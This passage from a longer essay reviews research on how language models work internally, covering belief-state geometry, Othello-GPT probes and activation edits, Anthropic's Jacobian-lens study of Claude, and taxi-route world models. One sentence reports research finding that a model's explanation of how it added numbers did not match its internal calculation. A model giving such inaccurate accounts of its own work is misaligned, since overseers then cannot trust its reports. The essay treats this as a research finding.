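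The loop used more computation than the single call, which may account for part of the gain. But it also gave the model information it could not have obtained by writing more, such as whether its correction worked. The genetics databases behind GeneGPT contained the answers, whereas an error message indicates that something is wrong and the model still has to work out the repair.

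## Why the training goal does not fix the method

Different methods can produce the same output distribution. Even a pocket calculator's answers count as draws from a distribution, and a calculator that answers 15 to 7 + 8 may look up the sum in a table, count up from seven or add binary numbers. The form of the output therefore does not support the sceptic's premise that a system fitted to data in this way works by surface statistics.

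This is also true of distributions with real uncertainty. A program that gives a total of seven on two dice a probability of one sixth may have counted the combinations, or it may have stored a number that somebody else worked out. We can't tell which from one answer. Answers about unfamiliar dice, such as eleven-sided ones, would be better evidence, since a program that only stores numbers would have none for them.

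### The arguments against "just"

Millière and Buckner's charge of redescription goes back to their earlier paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They write that it would be a mistake to argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. They accept such an argument only if it comes with evidence that this kind of system is incapable of the ability. This evidence is easy to provide for an n-gram model that uses three-word sequences, which cannot make a verb agree with a subject ten words earlier because it never takes both into account. The known limits on transformers are much narrower. For example, they probably cannot track cups through a long series of swaps without writing anything down.

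Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who reduce a model to next-token prediction stop there. At a lower level the model only does arithmetic, yet people don't call it just a number cruncher. They answer that developers adjusted the model's numbers to predict tokens, which makes predicting tokens part of the system's function. Post-training adjusts the same numbers to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning these are also part of its function. They compare the system to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds. They still count WD-40 as a water displacer, no matter how many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers don't seem to have reformulated it for that use.

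They also argue that token prediction alone explains too little. A model trained on baseball and one trained on baking both predict tokens, so this shared description cannot explain why only the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s.

Both arguments are right about the word "just", but neither establishes how a model produces its answers. An n-gram table built from baseball reports would also do better on text about pitchers than on text about whisking eggs. Grzankowski and colleagues propose that models learn a network of associations among tokens, and many sceptics would accept that as a description of surface statistics.

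A sceptic could also argue that next-token training makes some mechanisms likelier than others, even if it does not entail any particular one. McCoy and colleagues reasoned this way when they correctly predicted that GPT-4 would have trouble with improbable answers. A system's history is legitimate evidence about how it works, but it is less clear which mechanism that history makes likelier.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training favours variational induction, a method close to that of experimental science. An investigator using this method varies the circumstances of an event and notes which changes affect the outcome. For a language model, the circumstances are the tokens in the context and the outcome is the next token. Across a large corpus, replacing "France" with "Italy" after "the capital of" changes what comes next, while adding "of course" usually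 does not. Pietsch concludes that models infer causal and definitional structure rather than only interpolating. This remains a hypothesis because the argument is based on the training procedure and the architecture, not on measurements inside a trained network. A corpus also isn't a controlled experiment, so words that merely tend to appear together can look like causes.

### What a perfect predictor must keep track of

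A more exact way to argue from the training goal is to work out what good prediction requires. Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, does this for hidden Markov models. At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's probabilities over the hidden states, given the tokens so far, are called a belief state.

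Each new token changes the belief state according to Bayes' rule:

new belief in *j* = Σ<sub>i</sub> (old belief in *i*) × *P*(token, *j* | *i*) ÷ *P*(token)

Here *P*(token, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a process in state *i* emits the observed token and moves to state *j*. Dividing by the token's overall probability makes the new beliefs add up to one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The process has three hidden states, which differ in whether a 0, a 1 or a random bit comes next. An observer who doesn't know where the process is in its cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3.

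Suppose the observer sees a 1. If a 1 was due, which has weight 1/3, a random bit is due next. If a random bit was due and came out as 1, which has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, a 0 is due next. After rescaling, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to a random bit being due and 1/3 to a 0 being due. Now the observer sees a 0. If a random bit was due, it had a 1/2 chance of being 0, so this case has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and a 0 is due next. If a 0 was due, the case keeps its weight of 1/3, and a 1 is due next. The observer now considers a 0 and a 1 equally likely to be due.

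| Tokens seen | Belief that 0 is due | Belief that 1 is due | Belief that a random bit is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The chance that the next token is 0 is the same in every row, so a system judged on that prediction alone could treat the three situations as one. Its predictions would then be worse one step later. If the next token is 0, the token after that must be 1 in the row for "1, 0", but 0 in the row for "0, 1". The training loss covers every position in a text, so it penalises a model that has lost the information it needs for later predictions.

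Predicting this process's output is also more complicated than generating it. The process needs only three states, but an observer can pass through seven belief states, and in four of them the observer is unsure which state the process is in.

The argument is incomplete for transformers. A recurrent network carries a summary from one token to the next and must keep every useful distinction in it. A transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, so it could leave a distinction uncomputed until it is needed. Shai and colleagues therefore treat belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test.

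### Belief states in small transformers

They trained small transformers, with four layers and 64 numbers in each residual vector, on sequences from two artificial processes. The first process has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

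Shai and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the belief state from the network's activations, so each estimated probability was a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. The estimates reproduced the fractal. It appeared gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the architecture. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression does not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

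In this first process, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that stored only those probabilities would have passed the same tests. The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No two positions are correlated, so counting how often pairs of bits occur together would not help predict the sequence. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities, so those probabilities do not determine the belief state.

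Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these belief states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95). They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favors the belief states, because the researchers measured the representations after fitting a regression to them. But a regression can only recover distinctions that the activations contain, and a network that kept only next-token probabilities would have lost many of the distinctions between belief states.

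The regression recovered the belief states of the second process only when it used all the layers together. This makes sense, since the last layer has to supply only the next token's probabilities.

These results are evidence against a crude version of the mechanism premise, in which a next-token predictor stores only which tokens tend to follow which. They don't address the part of the premise about what tokens stand for. The hidden states of these processes don't stand for anything outside the sequence, and theorists define a belief state entirely by the tokens it predicts. For these processes, a sceptic could correctly call a belief state a sophisticated statistic.

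The networks were also tiny, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. Perfect prediction does not require a linear arrangement of belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Because the linear arrangement depends on which solution training finds, theorists could not have deduced it from the training objective.

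### How the architecture changes the calculation

Exact belief updating is sequential, because each new belief depends on the one before. Attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers deal with this mismatch. They found that attention computes something close to

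starting belief + Σ<sub>s</sub> (belief from token *s* alone − starting belief)

Attention adds up a separate correction from each earlier token, calculated as if that token were the only one in the input. In one of the processes studied, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a token five places further away has about 5% as much influence. The sums differ from the correct belief states and form a different fractal. The layer's second operation, which works on each vector separately, then converts the sums into close matches for the correct belief states.

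Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention weights and the vectors from theory and then found them in the trained networks, which is much stronger evidence about mechanism than a successful regression. Their results also show that the training goal was only part of the explanation, because the architecture determined how the network approximated the target that the goal set.

Other kinds of network reach similar representations by other methods. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers. For some processes, the networks used a more compact description than the usual list of probabilities over hidden states. Its mathematical form is familiar from quantum theory, although the processes were entirely classical. Many different sets of hidden states can generate the same sequences,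 so a network need not represent the set that a researcher chose.

All of these networks learned artificial sequences. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved closer to real language by having Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, write 400,000 short documents while software pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone and compared the new model's activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the documents were generated.

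A regression recovered those beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49. Its best guess of the current direction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore came from recognising the direction from nearby text, which is possible without learning the ring. Only the difference of about 0.08 is evidence that the first transformer had learned how the hidden variable moves.

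### A proof about longer passages

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, next-token training has long-range benefits, even though it rewards a model for the next token and never for a coherent page. This contradicts the common objection that such training is short-sighted.

Cao and Vempala's proof uses distinguishers, which are programs that read a context and the next *k* tokens and output 1 if they detect a fault, such as an ungrammatical sentence or an invalid step in a calculation. A distinguisher's advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's text than for real text. When *k* is at least four, for example, a distinguisher can easily catch a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss can produce a model against which no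 distinguisher up to a given size has an advantage above a chosen small limit.

Any successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If its advantage is *a*, multiplying the probability of every *k*-token passage it flags by *e*<sup>−*a*</sup> and then rescaling the probabilities reduces the loss by at least *a*² ÷ 4*k* per token. Suppose a grammar checker flags 15% of a model's ten-token passages and 5% of real ones. Its advantage is 0.1, so the correction reduces the loss by at least 0.01 ÷ 40, or 0.00025 per token.

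A slightly larger network can include both the distinguisher and the correction. If the best network of the larger size does not improve the loss by as much as the correction would, no such distinguisher can exist. Developers don't need to know what the distinguisher would have checked. The loss has a floor, so improvements of this size must eventually run out. Cao and Vempala show that training networks of two sizes is enough at least 90% of the time if the starting size is chosen at random from a large enough range.

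The theorem covers recurrent networks, not transformers, and its assumptions are demanding. The network must reach the lowest loss possible for its size on the true distribution of texts, rather than on a finite corpus, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The network's size grows fairly slowly with *k* and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with *k*.

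Cao and Vempala's example suggests why some overhead of this kind is hard to avoid. Writing true sentences about the prime factors of large numbers is easy if you choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that has to complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" must instead factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers. So although the chain rule makes next-token prediction and whole-document generation equivalent as probability distributions, they are not equivalent as computations.

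The theorem is a good answer to the claim that the next-token objective can reward only local plausibility. It does not show how a model meets the standard, because the distinguishers take only text as input.

### Shortcuts and failures of planning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task that next-token training can fail to teach. The model receives a scrambled list of the connections in a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre. It also receives the end point of one arm and has to write the route from the centre to that point. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each point has only one onward connection.

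During training, the model predicts each step with the correct route so far in its context, which is called teacher forcing. It can therefore get every step after the first right by looking up the last point in the list. Once it has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later steps about choosing an arm. When it writes a whole route by itself, it picks an arm more or less at random, so with five arms it reaches the goal about a fifth of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this failure to the training method, not the transformer architecture.

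This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem, which doesn't apply here because training has failed to minimise the loss. A model that guesses among five arms has a loss of log 5, or about 1.6, on the first step, while a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Reaching the lowest possible loss would require the model to plan, but gradual improvement from a random starting point doesn't necessarily lead to planning. Intermediate steps can help. A model that first traced the route backwards from the goal would need only lookups, and Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work in which models could learn multi-step tasks once the training text spelled out each step.

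In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define a belief state as a summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the text itself would. Next-token training does not guarantee that a transformer's final-layer vector will be such a summary, because attention gives the network direct access to earlier tokens. They argue that transformers therefore often learn complicated shortcuts that fit the training data but generalise poorly.

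As a remedy, Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective, in which the network also learns to predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If the network succeeds at both objectives, the vector must be a belief state. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token, the vector and that token give the next vector, and repeating these steps gives the probabilities of the entire future. Teoh and colleagues report better results than ordinary next-token training on tests of planning, reasoning and world modelling. These gains would be surprising if next-token training already produced the best internal summary.

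Training can preserve information without collecting it in one place, so their claim is compatible with the experiments of Shai and colleagues, who also did not find the belief states of the second process they tested in the final layer.

Even a complete account of ideal prediction would not settle how far a network's learning extends beyond its training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how a network will handle sequences held out from its training. That depends on whether the network represents similar situations in similar ways, which depends partly on its architecture.

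For large language models, the theory is mainly a source of hypotheses. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't calculate the ideal beliefs and compare them with a model's activations. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used artificial sequences instead in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, and recovered belief states from the activations of six open models. However, the model they studied most closely typically predicted only as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five tokens. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Google's Gemma-2-9B on ordinary text and found 13 candidates for belief states, only one of which had support from both a prediction test and an intervention on the activations.

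## What has been found inside trained models

Theories of prediction suggest what a trained network might represent, but researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it does. They have examined models ranging from small networks trained on a board game to Anthropic's Claude. The results are the most direct test of the sceptic's premise that a system fitted to data works by surface statistics.

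### What counts as evidence

Researchers usually start with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some fact from a network's activations. The regression that recovered belief states from small transformers was one such probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but this is weak evidence that the network worked it out, because the activations are computed from the input and may simply preserve it. For example, a probe that had learned the rules of chess could work out the final position of a game directly from the written record of its moves, without the network.

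Researchers can strengthen the case with two further tests. They can edit the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's output changes to match. They can also check whether the model uses the same pattern for several tasks. If a pattern represents France, replacing it with the pattern for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. If only the answer about the capital changes, the pattern might just be a link to the word "Paris".

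### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the players put their discs, but not what colour those discs are now.

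Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of randomly chosen legal Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games that could not have been in its training data, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

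Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty. Answering "empty" every time would be right for about 53% of squares. A probe with one hidden layer was right for 98.3% in the trained network's best layer. But the same kind of probe was right for about 75% on an untrained network with random parameters, so a probe's score means little without this comparison.

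To test whether Othello-GPT used the information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They did this in five successive layers, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original colour. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's top ten predictions and counted the errors. One wrong move counts as two errors, since the list includes an illegal move and omits a legal one.

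| Edit to the activations | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, giving a board that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

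The result for unreachable boards is the most persuasive. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow them. Its predictions still fitted the altered board, with about one misplaced move in every 33 cases.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the reasoning behind editing a model's activations with a creature that calls out legal Othello moves near a grid of two kinds of seeds. The grid matches the current game, but the match could be a coincidence or a by-product. If someone moved a seed and the creature's next call was legal only on the altered grid, the grid would have to be involved in choosing the call. Editing the activations corresponds to moving the seed.

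### What later work changed

Li and colleagues thought the representation of the board was essentially nonlinear because a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, never got more than about 80% of squares right. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probe did poorly because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent.

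The linear probe failed because a disc's colour is the product of two numbers, which no weighted sum of them can reproduce. One number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the other is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe could still learn which squares were empty. If it recognised all of those and guessed the colour of each disc at random, it would score about 76%, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

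Nanda and colleagues' linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty". They could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a fixed vector at each layer, as the table shows. So a probe can miss information in a network if the researchers describe that information differently from the way the network encodes it.

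Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the calculation. In the first layer, attention carries each move to later positions in the sequence, marking that move's square as occupied. A probe that only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones was right 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% after it. Attention is carried out by separate units called heads, some of which attend only to one player's moves.

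They did not fully explain how the network calculates the colours. The network cannot be replaying the game move by move, as a person would, because a game can take 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a version with a single layer.

Not everything the network does depends on a complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough by then, because few squares are still empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts that bypass it.

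The clean result also depended on the training data. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 games between expert players. It made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games. There were far fewer expert games, and they were less varied because the players were trying to win, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

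### A lens for ordinary text

Researchers who study models trained on Othello know in advance what to look for, because the board has 64 squares and each has three possible states. Ordinary text offers no such list, so Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used the model's own vocabulary as the list in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied the company's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

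Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated a matrix (a grid of numbers):

*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>(*t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the residual vector at position *t* in that layer, and *h*<sub>final</sub>(*t*′) is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in *h*(*t*) changes *h*<sub>final</sub>(*t*′). Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that effects specific to one prompt contribute little and general tendencies remain.

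To read an activation with the Jacobian lens, researchers multiply it by the matrix *J* and apply the network's usual last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and applies the last step directly, as if every layer represented information in the same way as the final one. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier layers.

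In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings are mostly uninterpretable. In the last few, they match the next token. In the layers between, many of the words neither repeat the input nor predict the next token. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readings included "nine", then "seven" in later layers, and finally the rest of "crookedly".

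The J-space is the set of patterns that the lens identifies. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Changing a step in the middle

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, the answer became "6".

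Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step for another from the same category made the matching answer the most probable one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the patterns for the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. If the swaps worked only because the pattern for "ant" contains a trace of "6" and so inserts the answer directly, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

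Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens had found the part of the representation that matters for the model's answers. They built a separate pattern for each middle step from prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then split each pattern into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of 90 answers as intended, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. When they held the lens part fixed, swapping the remainder changed only 6%.

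Similar edits changed what the model wrote several words later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" already appeared in the readings at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "light", the ending became "morning light". The edit also changed "coming" to "morning", so the choice of rhyme had influenced the word before it. Next-word probabilities always reflect what is likely to follow, and this experiment identifies an activation pattern through which a planned word affects them.

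### What the model does with and without these patterns

The model uses the same pattern to answer many questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the same edit changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. This is the third kind of evidence, use across tasks, and it makes it unlikely that the model stores its answers to each question separately.

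The results were less consistent when the researchers systematically tested 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, with four different questions for each category. Only 76 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens's readings before the edit, so the lens may have missed the pattern the model was using, or the model may have been using another method.

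Other tasks do not seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though that task also requires knowledge of the language.

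They found the same division in a task about line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When they asked it how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and editing them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not change where the model broke lines.

Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a passage. It did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on several other tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. On two-step questions, the strongest version of the edit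 reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Performance on school arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if written text can hold the intermediate results instead.

The division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is less clear than Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), suggests. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the things the model can do without the J-space, but the edited model fell below Haiku 4.5 on tasks including TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues admit they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

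### Limits and outside responses

The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The lens's output is also an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without showing how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also can't tell whether the early layers lack such patterns or the lens fails to detect them.

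The J-space already exists in the base model. This matters for the mechanism premise because it means training to predict text was enough to produce the J-space. Post-training changed its contents.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

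Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, to respond. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Signals in the brain circulate and can sustain themselves, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. An estimate of 25 active concepts also seems high to them, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. They think many of the 25 are facets of one idea, and later analyses by the Anthropic team support this.

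They also asked for evidence of ignition, a sudden all-or-nothing switch that occurs when information enters the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues have since fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names in varying proportions. The early layers tracked the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the layers settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache say that these results point to a system with limited capacity, and that it isn't yet clear whether its limits resemble those of the brain.

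Dehaene and Naccache wrote these comments over several rounds of discussion with a member of the Anthropic team, who revised the paper partly in response, so they aren't an independent review. More importantly, Anthropic studied its own models, and outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations to check the results. Anthropic has released code for the method and a demonstration on open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which collects the invited responses, also includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Nanda led the later Othello work and now works at Google DeepMind.

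### A street map that does not fit together

A model can represent many facts correctly and still lack a coherent picture of the whole. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is accurate for individual squares, but if errors occurred independently, a probe that was right for 99.6% of squares would get all 64 right on only about 77% of boards.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested coherence directly by training transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always predicted legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads.

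Teoh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the study's 91 million random routes. They trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not leveled off after a single pass. Some of the faults in the original maps may have come from stopping training too early. The table compares ordinary next-token training with their own method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal vector.

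| Test | Next-token training | With the added objective | A correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Same continuation after different routes to the same intersection | 65% | 71% | 100% |

The perfect scores for legal turns mean little, since a model needs to produce only one legal turn at each intersection. The clearest failure involves intersections that can be reached by more than one route. A driver's next move should depend on the current position and the destination, not on the streets already taken. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the ordinary model continued differently in 35% of cases. To that extent, its output depended on the sequence of turns rather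 than the location.

However, a model that had learned only common sequences of turns would struggle with the detours. The ordinary model still completed 85% of the routes when the software replaced 75% of its choices with random legal turns. Its map was wrong in many places but good enough for most routes. The added objective reduced the faults without eliminating them, so a transformer can learn a better map than ordinary training gives it.

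Teoh and colleagues say that researchers still debate whether language models learn world models. They cite this work and a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues as evidence of incoherent world models, and the Othello results as evidence on the other side.

### Arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. Readings of the model's activations ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 in later layers and 49 in the last ones. Edits to the activations confirmed that each result affected the answer at the layers where it ranked highest.

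This shows that the model computes intermediate results in the right order, but not how it gets from 21 to 42. It could use a general procedure for doubling, a memorised fact or several partial rules that happen to agree. Most swaps of number words failed, which leaves the same uncertainty. A model's own account of its method isn't a reliable guide either. Dehaene and Naccache cite 2025 research by the same Anthropic group, which found that a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to its internal calculation.

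Teoh and colleagues tested transformers on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The transformer with ordinary next-token training solved 33.1% of such puzzles, and the best version with the added objective solved 58.7%.

Most of the false calculations were in the final equation. When the earlier steps had made the target impossible to reach, the models tended to write an equation that ended in the target anyway. The last equation in the training examples always ends in the target, so that number is by far the most probable ending. The error resembles the cipher mistakes that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4, where the model gave a probable answer instead of the correct one.

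### How much "surface statistics" still explains

The premise about mechanism is false for Othello-GPT. No token in a game record gives the colour of a square, yet the network calculates it, and its predictions change when researchers edit the result. A sceptic could reply that the moves determine the board, so the board is just an elaborate statistic of the text. The same would be true of the position a person works out from the same list of moves. If that counts as a statistic of the text, the premise would apply to any calculation and would no longer count against a language model.

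The evidence from Claude is narrower. Its answers to many two-step questions depend on a concept that appears nowhere in the text, and the same concept can be used in several kinds of answer. This is hard to reconcile with a model that relies only on which words occur together. But the experiments cover short questions with known intermediate steps, and the edits often failed even on those. They provide little evidence about the nine tenths or more of the activity that lies outside the J-space.

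Automatic processing outside the J-space is not necessarily shallow. For example, to break a line in the right place, a model has to keep track of the line's length in characters, even though tokens don't show how many characters they contain. Dehaene and Naccache note that language models keep this count even when it doesn't enter the J-space.

Surface statistics is still a fair description of some of what these networks do. The taxi model's dependence on the route, the forced equations in Countdown and perhaps Othello-GPT's late-game shortcuts all fit it to some degree. But the taxi and Othello networks also contain usable, if imperfect, representations of a map or a board, so a shortcut in one situation isn't evidence that a model relies on shortcuts everywhere. Whether a model relies on surface statistics has to be tested for particular models and tasks, and nobody has yet identified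 the mechanism behind most of what large language models do.

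## Abilities that appear with scale

Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the reason. In 2022, Google's PaLM scored above chance with the same kind of architecture and objective but 540 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) recount this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. This example shows how unreliable the training objective is as a guide to what a model will be unable to do.

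Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They list dozens of examples, including arithmetic, exam questions and unscrambling words. But the size at which an ability appears can vary. In one study, training on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, but another group soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design.

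### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appears suddenly as models grow, or that the results of smaller models don't predict it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that neither is enough. They reserve the word for cases where a system develops a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of what it does. For example, engineers can use the pressure and density of water to predict how it flows through a pipe, without tracking individual molecules.

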